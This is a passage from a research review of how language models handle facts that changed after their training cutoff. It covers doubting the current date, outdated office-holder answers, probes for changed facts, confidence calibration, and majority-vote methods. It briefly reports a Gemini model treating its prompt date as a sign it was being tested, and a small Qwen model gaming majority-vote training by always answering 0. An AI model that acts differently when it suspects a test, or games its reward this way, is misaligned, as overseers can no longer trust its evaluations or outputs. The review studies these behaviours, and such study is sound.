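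An earlier model, Gemini 2.5, made a similar mistake. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, described the model treating dates in 2025 as a fault in the user's system clock. When the user objected, the model apologized and then placed April 3, 2025 about a year in the future.

Web search does not entirely solve the problem either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's post with examples from February 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found and gave the right name, but its reasoning described the search results from 2026 as possible satire or an alternate reality. In another case, it took the date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested. The user notes that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the doubt mainly wasted effort. The greater risk is that the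 model acts on its doubt and discards a correct source.

In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why models doubt the date. The team asked models to summarize 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often a response, or the reasoning behind it, expressed doubt about the year. They then fine-tuned several copies of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 requests, changing only the example responses. The copy trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date, but those trained on responses from two unrelated models did not. The doubt therefore came mostly from the fine-tuning responses, not from pretraining on old text alone.

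Only 734 of the 10,000 requests had a response that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for just those requests was enough to produce the doubt, and replacing them with the other models' responses removed it. But deleting the 734 examples had almost no effect. The team thinks the habit fits with the rest of Gemini's responses, so it comes back unless other examples replace the deleted ones. If that is right, removing the bad examples won't be enough, and a developer should add examples of a model accepting a surprising date. The habit may not be unique to Gemini. In quick tests, one reader of Google DeepMind's post found Qwen, a Chinese model, nearly as prone to it as Google's open Gemma models.

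Doubting a date is sometimes correct. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), researchers changed the date in the system prompts of small models and measured the effect on standard tests. Two Llama models lost 10 percentage points or more on some combinations of date and test, and in those cases 11 to 52 percent of their responses contained a refusal or questioned the date. The dates included 1941 and 3846. A model cannot be running before its own training data ended, so it has good grounds to reject 1941. It has no such grounds for rejecting a date a year or two after its cutoff, which is exactly when most people will be using it. (Questioning the date is still no reason to fail at arithmetic.)

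### When the model has learned the newer fact

A model that gets both dates right may still give an outdated answer when the newer one is in its training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo2 models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Winter Olympics or the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4 percent of the time, and a real but older answer 81 percent of the time. Either the models had never properly learned the newer answer, or they had learned it but still gave the older one.

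Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) aimed to distinguish these two cases in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, head coaches and chairpersons. They kept only handovers where one person held the post at a time, the successor followed directly, and the predecessor had served long enough for people to write about their time in the post.

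For each handover they compared two questions. The plain one asks who holds the position. The dated one begins "As of" and gives a date within the successor's term. Instead of letting the model write freely, they measured how probable each of the two names was as an answer. For a name of *n* tokens the score is

*s*(name | question) = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Averaging keeps long names from losing merely because they are long. A conflict is a case where the older name scores higher on the plain question and the newer name scores higher on the dated one.

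Across all the records, the models preferred the older name 53 to 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance, presumably because they barely knew many of the people. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a filter for recoverable knowledge. A record counts only if the newer name scores at least −3 on the dated question, or a typical probability of about 5 percent per token. The smallest model passed this filter on 28 percent of the records and Llama-3.1-8B on 66 percent.

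| Model | Conflicts among filtered records | Newer name wins with a date added | Newer name wins with "give the current fact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

When the researchers put a short date such as "In 2021:" before the plain question, the newer name won in 61 to 81 percent of the conflict cases (third column). The researchers had selected these cases because a dated question brought out the newer name, so another dated question was likely to do the same. The result therefore doesn't show that adding a date fixes most outdated answers, and a date can't supply a newer name that the model never learned. For Llama-3.1-8B, conflict cases made up 10.3 percent of the filtered records, and the newer name won in 81 percent of those cases, or about 8 percent of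 the filtered records.

Asking for the current, most up-to-date fact (last column) worked much less well than giving a date, although the two requests mean nearly the same thing to a person. Perhaps "current" only points a model to whatever present its training text implies, while a year points it to documents that mention that year. Users can easily apply this by writing the date into the question. But the experiment used dates within the successor's term, often years before the model's cutoff, and a date after the cutoff may not work as well.

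To look for the conflict inside the models, Hossain and colleagues also copied the activations at a single layer from the dated question into the plain one, which switched the preferred name in 72 to 85 percent of cases. The newer name was evidently in the weights, but the plain question did not elicit it.

It is less clear why the older name wins. The training data may name the earlier holder far more often, as with Tom Wolf. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. This pattern would be expected if mentions of successors from earlier years had caught up with those of their predecessors, while later successors hardly appeared in the data. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they did not measure how often each name appeared in the training data.

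All four were small base models, and the conflicts may be rarer or more common in the large, fine-tuned models that people use. The results also depend on the method of scoring two given names. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, the output was often not a name, and none of their interventions reliably produced the newer name.

Correcting these answers would first require finding them. The four models had conflicts about largely different facts. Of the 1,287 handovers that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six caused one in all four, so a general list of risky questions would not help much. A vote over several samples would probably favor the older name, since the model prefers it. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to recognize the conflicts from a model's activations, but its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, far below that of Elbadry and colleagues'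 probe for facts that had changed since the cutoff.

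## Does a model's confidence fall when its answer is outdated?

A model's confidence falls somewhat when its answer is outdated, at least in the small models that researchers have tested, but not enough to show which answers need checking. Elbadry and colleagues compared correct and outdated answers by the entropy of the model's output probabilities, where low entropy means high confidence. Of the outdated answers, 31 percent had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the model were equally confident in both kinds. But the overlap was large, and a rule that flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy still missed 55 percent of the outdated ones.

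Those figures cover only answers that were already outdated at the cutoff, such as Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain. The training data may have included some articles about Tuchel's successor, which would make the model less confident in answering "Tuchel". A model may be even more confident in answers that became outdated after the cutoff. For example, Tom Wolf was still governor of Pennsylvania at the cutoff, so the training data would not have included articles about a newer governor in office.

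### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues therefore looked for a signal of change inside the models. Their dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, each with a dated list from Wikidata of the people or organizations that held a position. Every question names a year between 2010 and 2026, and the researchers kept only years in which the position had a single holder throughout. They copied Wikidata on April 27, 2026, so a fact counts as changed if its holder on that date differs from its holder at the model's training cutoff.

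When a model writes the first word of its answer, each of its layers holds a list of a few thousand numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

A positive score predicts that the fact has changed. The researchers chose the weights using 80 percent of the facts and tested the probe on the other 20 percent. They put all questions about the same fact in the same group, because otherwise the probe could have memorized which facts had changed.

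A probe could also score well just by detecting the year in the question, since a question about 2015 can't concern a change after a 2022 cutoff. To prevent this, the researchers trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after each model's cutoff year. The table shows how much difference that made.

| Model | Weights | Cutoff used | AUROC, all years | AUROC, only years after the cutoff |
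|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.914 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.923 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.827 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.801 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.828 |

The year in a question may still help a little in predicting whether the answer has changed. According to the paper's appendix, the labeling code marks a question as changed if the person in office in the year asked about started after the cutoff, so a question about 2026 is more likely to count as changed than one about 2024. But the year can't explain most of the result, because deleting the time words from the questions that had them lowered the average AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.881.

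The probe also works to some extent on kinds of facts it was not trained on. The researchers extended the dataset to 18 kinds, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the remaining one. The AUROC averaged 0.821 across all kinds and models.

### Why the older methods scored near chance

On the same questions, token probability and similar measures averaged between 0.49 and 0.54, and semantic entropy averaged 0.54. Three methods that read truth or uncertainty from a model's activations reached 0.53 to 0.56.

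These results do not show that the models were as confident in their answers about changed facts as about unchanged ones, because the models had little accurate information about these subjects. For 46 to 76 percent of all the questions, depending on the model, the fact had not changed and the model gave a wrong answer that was not the name of a past holder. Only 7 to 22 percent were unchanged facts that the model got right.

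A good measure of doubt should flag all those wrong answers, but doing so lowers its score in this test because the facts had not changed. A method could therefore be good at finding errors and still score near 0.5 at finding changed facts. The entropy comparison is better evidence about confidence because it sets outdated answers directly against correct ones.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the models represent change separately from correctness and uncertainty. They trained a probe for each of the three and compared the directions that the probes' weights define in the space of activations. The angle between the direction for change and either of the others was always within about 5 degrees of a right angle (the cosine was at most 0.090 in absolute value).

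A near-right angle is weak evidence on its own, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The probes for correctness and uncertainty were also nearly perpendicular to each other, with cosines of at most 0.15, even though their scores were clearly correlated (−0.13 to −0.40). The scores for change correlated more weakly with correctness (−0.12 to −0.02) and with uncertainty (at most 0.20 in either direction).

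A better test is to remove the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and train a new probe for change on what is left. If the old probe had only been combining correctness and uncertainty, the new one would do much worse, but the AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Removing ten directions for correctness, or ten for uncertainty, changed it by at most 0.006. So the probe uses information that these measures of confidence don't capture, although the test doesn't show what that information is.

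### How could the weights record a change they never saw?

Training data that ends in September 2022 can't include Josh Shapiro taking office as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023. But it can contain good reasons to expect a new governor, since the state limits governors to two consecutive terms, Tom Wolf was near the end of his second, and an election was due in November. A probe that picks up such reasons would be detecting the model's expectation of a change, which it could form without any record of one.

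The simplest forecast uses only how often a position changed hands before the cutoff and how much time has passed since. Elbadry and colleagues calculated such a score for each question without using the model. Its AUROC was 0.709, higher than that of any confidence method, while the probe reached 0.905 on the same questions. The forecast's improvement over chance (0.5) was therefore about half the probe's.

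That comparison leaves out the 8 percent of questions about positions with no recorded change before the cutoff. The history score can't rank those questions, so it gets 0.5 on them, while the probe gets 0.777.

The history score assumes that each position changes hands at a constant rate. It ignores how long the current holder has served, when the next election is and whether a coach's team is losing. A model may have learned all of these from its training data, so the gap between 0.709 and 0.905 does not show that it detected the change. A fairer comparison for the probe would be a forecaster with access to everything published before the cutoff. If the forecaster also scored about 0.9, information from before the cutoff would be enough to explain the probe's score.

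Stated cutoffs are inexact, so some models may have seen changes that the researchers assumed they had not. To test how much the exact date matters, Elbadry and colleagues allowed for an error of up to 12 months either way in each cutoff and dropped the facts from the probe's training data whose labels could change within that range. On the larger dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.840. The probe evidently works without an exact date, but the test questions kept their original labels, so a model may still have read about some of the changes.

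The probe works best on facts that people have written about often. The researchers counted how often the holders' names appear near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. A forecast would improve with more text to draw on, but so would the chance that a model had seen a report of the change. (Dolma is also only a stand-in, since none of the six models was trained on it.)

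The researchers suggest that a model weighs the competing holders as it retrieves an answer and stores the result, but does not use that result in what it writes. Their evidence that the result goes unused is indirect. Removing one direction from the activations changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and fewer than 10 percent from three other models. Adding more of it made the outdated name less likely. But this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that the probe reads, so the experiment does not show whether a model uses the information that the probe picks up.

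### The same questions to two models

To check that the probe detects something specific to each model, the researchers gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between their two cutoffs. For example, a handover in March 2023 came after Llama-2's data ends (September 2022) but before Llama-3.1's does (December 2023). On 742 such questions, the probability that Llama-2 got the higher score was 0.995. The corresponding probability was at least 0.975 for every pair tested, including Mistral and Llama-3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart.

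These numbers are not decisive, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. Llama-2's probe learned to give high scores to facts that changed in early 2023, and Llama-3.1's learned to give them low ones.

Two probes trained on a single model, one with labels for a 2022 cutoff and one with labels for a 2023 cutoff, would probably disagree in the same way. Running that experiment would show how much of the difference comes from the labels.

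A second reason to doubt these results is that the probes may have been tested on facts they were trained on. The largest comparison used 985 questions, or 28 percent of the dataset, so some were almost certainly about facts outside the fifth that the researchers had set aside for testing. In some other experiments, the researchers rotated the groups so that no probe scored a fact it had been trained on. If they didn't do that here, the results may partly reflect memorized training labels, which would help explain why they are so close to 1 when the same method reaches only 0.80 to 0.93 on new facts.

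Neither objection affects the results on new facts, and another check supports them. Models sometimes give an outdated answer even though the fact has not changed since their cutoff. For example, when asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama-2 named Toshiba instead of Sharp. If the probe merely reacted to old names, it would score these answers similarly to outdated answers about facts that had changed. But its average score for Llama-2's outdated answers was −5.66 when the fact had not changed and +4.09 when it had, and the other five models showed the same pattern.

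### Choosing which answers to check

Elbadry and colleagues considered a system that can look up only one answer in five. They ranked the test questions by several signals, checked the top 20 percent against Wikidata, and counted how many of the outdated answers they caught.

| Signal used to rank the questions | Outdated answers caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
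| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| How often the position changed hands before the cutoff | 49% |
| Probe for change | 63% |

The probes for change and correctness differed only in their training labels, so access to the activations can't explain the gap between them. In the simulation, every checked question got the right answer. A real search would sometimes fail, but that would affect all the signals.

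Selecting answers by first-token entropy found more than twice as many outdated ones as selecting at random. This is hard to reconcile with entropy's AUROC of 0.53 for finding changed facts, where 0.5 is chance, but a drop in confidence does seem somewhat useful here. Selecting by the history of changes did slightly better and requires no access to the model.

A separate comparison of four of the models counted only answers that named a real holder. The probe caught 66 percent of the outdated answers on average, while P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, caught 32 percent. None of the confidence methods averaged more than 34 percent, though for Llama-3.1 the best of them came closer to the probe, catching 46 percent against the probe's 54 percent.

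Some of these percentages are based on very few answers. In the whole dataset, Llama-2 gave 355 outdated answers about changed facts, but Qwen-2.5 gave only 37, and probably fewer than ten of those were to test questions.

The probe also misses many outdated answers by design, because it gives low scores when the fact had not changed since the cutoff. Toshiba for Dynabook is one such answer. In five of the six models, these answers outnumbered the outdated answers about facts that had changed. Gemma-2-9B gave 545 outdated answers about unchanged facts and 127 about changed ones, although the count includes questions about years well before its cutoff. A system that relied on the probe alone would leave most of the outdated answers about unchanged facts unchecked.

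Hossain and colleagues' detector was aimed at errors closer to the Dynabook kind. Its near-chance score doesn't contradict the results of Elbadry and colleagues, because the two detectors had different tasks. Every record in Hossain and colleagues' dataset was a handover, so telling changed facts from unchanged ones wouldn't have helped. Their detector had to pick out the handovers where the model knew the successor but still favored the predecessor. Signs that a governor is about to leave office, for example, are little help in predicting which of two names a model will prefer years later.

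### Beyond office-holders and small models

The evidence is thinner for other kinds of knowledge. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes a probe that uses activations from just before the model starts to write to predict whether its answer will be current or superseded. For Qwen-7B, the AUROC was 0.631 on 75 medical questions, 0.714 on 17 about software, 0.850 on 12 about policy and 0.316 on 36 about law. The non-medical samples are too small to support much of a conclusion, and the score for law is worse than guessing. The medical result was similar in a second model, Llama-8B, at 0.674. Both medical scores are well below that of the probe for office-holders, but this probe had a harder task because it had to predict what the model would answer, not only whether the fact had changed.

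All six models in Elbadry and colleagues' study have at most 9 billion weights, and none has a training cutoff later than June 2024. Larger models might show a clearer signal, since they store more facts about each subject and the probe did best on well-documented facts. They might also use the signal better, lowering their confidence without any probe. The study can't show whether either is true, and outsiders can't train a probe on the largest commercial models because their activations are private.

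Users can ask a model how confident it is, but recent research on stated confidence mostly concerns uncertainty in general, and good measurements on changed facts are hard to find. Meyer and colleagues, who found that stated confidence worked well on trivia, also had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about people's lives and state its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for those it contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, but 0.83 is high for false statements.

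How a model is asked to state its confidence can matter a great deal. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of the uncertain cases when it described its confidence in words, and in 80 percent when it gave a number. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. If confidence comes partly from such components, there is little reason to expect it to fall when the world changes.

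Letting a model think for longer may not help either. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident climate scientists were in statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident the more it was allowed to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right confidence level for 48.7 percent of the statements without a search engine and 89.3 percent with one. The reports print the level next to each statement, so the search may have just found the answer, which is also how a search would help with an outdated fact.

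### How often current models guess

The best-known current figures on overconfidence come from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its benchmark, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It penalizes wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

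If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, answers 12 wrongly and declines 18, its rate is 12/30, or 40 percent. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, not how often it is wrong overall.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with both models at maximum effort. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so later figures are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest rates on the new version as 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8 percent.

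A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model can achieve one by declining most of the questions it would get wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79 percent at its highest setting, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second. Neither is among the three models with the lowest rates. How often a model guesses seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it to handle uncertainty. *HALLMARK* similarly found that when models checked recent citations, differences in training appeared to matter more than how recent a model's cutoff was.

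None of these rates isolates outdated answers. The benchmark marks both an outdated answer (Wolf) and one that was never correct (Fetterman) as wrong, and it catches the outdated one only if its answer key is newer than the model's information. Training a model to say "I don't know" may also do little for outdated facts, because a model that has stored Wolf as governor isn't missing an answer. A model with a rate of 4 percent could still give many outdated names.

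A direct test would start with facts that a model knew at its cutoff and ask it what is true now. It would then compare the model's stated confidence on facts that have since changed with its confidence on facts that have not.

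## Do self-consistency methods penalize correct updates?

Self-consistency methods can penalize a correct update when a model has learned it but still gives the old answer more often. These methods treat the most common answer as most likely to be true, so if the model moderately prefers the old answer, they will almost certainly select it. Training the model on the selected answers can then make it stop giving the updated answer. This follows from arithmetic, but there seems to be no published test on facts that have changed, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics and science questions.

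A self-consistency vote can penalize a correct update only if both the old and new answers appear among the samples. If a model was trained entirely before Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania, its samples won't include the update, and the vote will repeat its outdated answer. But if its training data ends a few months after the handover, that data may include eight years of articles about Governor Wolf and a few months of articles about Governor Shapiro. The model may name Wolf in some samples and Shapiro in others. Both names can also appear when some of the samples are generated with a recent document in the prompt.

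### Three uses of agreement

Self-consistency was first used to choose an answer. The model usually writes out its reasoning in each sample, but a program counts only the final answers and returns the most common one. The 2022 paper *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* introduced the method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

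A program can also flag an answer for checking when a model's samples disagree. The 2022 paper found that a model's accuracy rose with the agreement among its samples, and suggested treating low agreement as low confidence. The program can use the share of samples in the largest group as the confidence, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes, or compute the semantic entropy over all the groups.

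The newest use of self-consistency is to supply a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a program scores them, usually against an answer key, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with a vote. It draws 64 answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. This training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition.

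### Why errors have to scatter

All three uses rely on wrong answers differing from one another. In arithmetic they often do, because there are many possible mistakes and each leads to a different number. A correct answer can then win with well under half of the votes.

*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows that voting among a model's answers can give very different results at the same level of accuracy, depending on whether the wrong answers agree. Suppose a model has written 20 answers to a question, eight of them correct, and a program picks nine at random and takes the most common answer. If the 12 wrong answers are all different, the vote is right 97.8 percent of the time. If they are all the same, it is right 20.5 percent of the time.

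Outdated answers are close to the second case. Years of news named Wolf as governor, so samples that miss the update will mostly name him too. Because these samples all draw on the same training text, ten of them naming Wolf are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose that only two answers ever appear, and that each sample names Shapiro with probability *p*. The chance that a majority of 15 samples names him is

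P(majority) = Σ C(15, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 8 to 15,

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 15 samples. The table also gives the semantic entropy that a very large number of samples would show.

| Chance that one sample gives the update | Majority of 5 gives it | Majority of 15 gives it | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.01% | 0.33 |
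| 30% | 16% | 5% | 0.61 |
| 45% | 41% | 35% | 0.69 |
| 55% | 59% | 65% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 84% | 95% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.99% | 0.33 |

Voting amplifies whichever answer already leads. If the model gives the right name 30 percent of the time when asked once, a vote over 15 samples returns that name only 5 percent of the time. But if a date in the question or a document raises the 30 percent to 70 percent, the same vote is right 95 percent of the time.

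The last column shows why disagreement is a poor detector here. Entropy is the same at 30 percent as at 70 percent, so it can't show which answer is the update. It is also lowest when one answer dominates, including when nearly all the samples give the old answer.

Taking more samples doesn't correct a majority vote when the model favors the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a two-answer vote into two parts. The first is sampling error, where the vote misses the answer the model favors. With *m* samples, the chance of this is at most exp(−2*m*(*p* − ½)²), where *p* is the probability that a sample gives the favored answer, and it soon becomes negligible as *m* grows. The second is that the model may favor the wrong answer. This error generally can't be identified without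 outside information, since a wrong majority can be just as decisive as a right one.

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it suppresses some correct updates. Suppose a model is asked about 100 updated facts, and a single sample is correct with probability 0.7 on each of 60 facts and 0.3 on each of the other 40. One sample per question gets 54 right on average, and a majority vote over 15 samples gets about 59 right. A developer who looks only at the total will see an improvement, although the expected number of correct answers among those 40 has fallen from 12 to about 2.

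### Training on the majority

When a vote only chooses an answer, the model itself doesn't change, and the next user can still draw a sample with the right name. A reward changes the weights. Zuo and colleagues mostly used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. Its advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

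Suppose three of ten samples name Shapiro, the correct updated answer, and seven name Wolf. Wolf wins the vote, so the seven Wolf answers get a reward of 1 and the three Shapiro answers get 0. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. Each Wolf answer has an advantage of +0.65 and each Shapiro answer has −1.53, so training makes the model less likely to answer Shapiro. With a current answer key, the rewards would be reversed, and the advantages would be −0.65 for Wolf and +1.53 for Shapiro.

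The next round starts with fewer samples naming Shapiro, so that answer is more likely to lose again. If only one sample in ten names him, its advantage is −3. Once all ten name Wolf, the rewards are identical and that question provides no training signal, but by then the model no longer produces the updated answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) generalizes this result. Under such a reward, the probability of the model's leading answer converges to 1 whether or not it is true.

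Yet the same reward tripled a model's score on a mathematics competition. Zuo and colleagues' explanation is again that errors scatter. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a mathematics problem. One is correct, two are the same wrong number, and the other seven are all different wrong numbers. The vote picks the repeated wrong number, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly get 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right. In the example with the governors, none of the rewards are right. When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, the most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of the samples. The vote picked the correct answer for only 37 percent of the problems, but 92 percent of the rewards were right.

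Their main results fit this explanation. Six models gained an average of 24 percentage points on MATH-500, which has open-ended mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, the average gain was 2.4 points, and one model got slightly worse. Wrong answers are more likely to match when there are fewer options, though GPQA also depends more on knowledge, which a model can't gain by training on its own answers.

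### Do correct minority answers survive?

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked three small models' accuracy on individual mathematics problems during this kind of training. Across the three models, accuracy fell on 21.6 percent of the problems, and only 0.7 percent were newly learned. Accuracy rarely recovered on the problems where it had fallen.

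The damage was greatest in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500, 53.8 percent of its problems degraded, against 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve. Among the problems it ended up failing, the correct answer had won about 58 percent of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. A narrow early lead may therefore not be enough to protect a correct update.

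Models can also learn to produce agreement for its own sake. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), long training on majority votes made the reward rise suddenly while accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to write sensible reasoning about a science problem and then give 0 as its final answer, whatever the question. It got the full reward because all its samples agreed.

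Majority-vote training can still be useful despite these failures. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can sometimes replace rewards based on checked answers, though it acknowledges that researchers still disagree about when training without labels works. *CoRE* (2026) reports that majority-vote training produced an average gain of 20.4 points across 42 model-test pairs. Its own method, which also gives credit to smaller groups of confident and coherent answers, gained 21.7 points.

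None of these experiments involved a fact that had changed. They show that training on votes can erase correct minority answers in mathematics, where errors can be spread across many different wrong answers. A correct update would be easier to erase if it had a single strong rival, such as Wolf, and Wolf led at the start. If Shapiro led, the same training would make the model more likely to answer Shapiro.

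### When every sample is wrong

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that can't be found by looking for disagreement among a model's answers. They asked each question 16 times, once with no randomness and 15 times with some. If all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they counted a self-consistent error. They tested how well several detectors could tell these errors from correct answers, using four small models and questions about trivia and school science.

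For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. Across all the models and both sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

The low scores are partly a result of how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose errors on which the samples never disagreed, so a measure of disagreement had nothing to detect. Such a measure can even do worse than guessing, because the samples sometimes vary when the answer is correct. Two other findings are more informative. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Detectors that don't rely on agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors. P(True), which has the model judge whether its answer is true, scored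 between 0.53 and 0.75 on them.

An outdated answer that the model gives every time is a self-consistent error, and the obvious explanation is that the training data predates the change. But Tan and colleagues did not separate outdated answers from other mistakes, so their results don't show how many self-consistent errors are outdated answers.

Reasoning models might seem less likely to repeat an error, since each sample has a chance to work through the question again. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found the opposite on mathematics and science questions. The experiment used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning step, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer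 *a*, this is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If three of five wrong samples agree and the other two each differ from all the rest, *C* is 6/20, or 0.3. If all five agree, it is 1. Turning reasoning on raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons (two models on five tests), typically by about 0.13. For the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, which could have distorted the comparison, but the increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that a model got wrong at least twice in both conditions.

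Agreement among errors matters most when fewer than half of the samples are correct. Reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 37 to 14 percent on average, which largely offset the overall harm. On MATH-500, voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Outdated facts probably wouldn't benefit from the same offset. Reasoning makes a model right more often in mathematics because the problem contains what the model needs to solve it, whereas a question about the current governor doesn't contain the governor's name. Reasoning could help if it led the model to consider when terms end or to recall a recent election, but it could also give the model more opportunities to settle on the familiar name. With only two candidate names, the wrong answers already coincide, so reasoning would help only if it raised the share of samples that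 give the update, and Althoubi's data can't show whether it does.

### How often voting backfires

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. On the worst question, Qwen's accuracy fell by 47 points. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many losses.

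Trusting agreement only when it was strong saved computation but barely changed accuracy in a test by Bahuguna. The rule accepted the leading answer if at least six of eight samples gave it, and otherwise took a 64-sample vote. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always taking the vote. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, the leading answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama.

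Giving confident samples more weight doesn't seem to work either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, it typically gave its chosen option odds of at least 700 million to one over the next best. Confidence was too high on both sides to help choose between them. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain majority.

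Bahuguna's two models are small and answered many of the questions little better than chance, so the backfire rates probably overstate the problem for current models. But any model can have such losses, because voting makes a model wrong more often when its most likely answer is wrong.

### Changing and disputed facts

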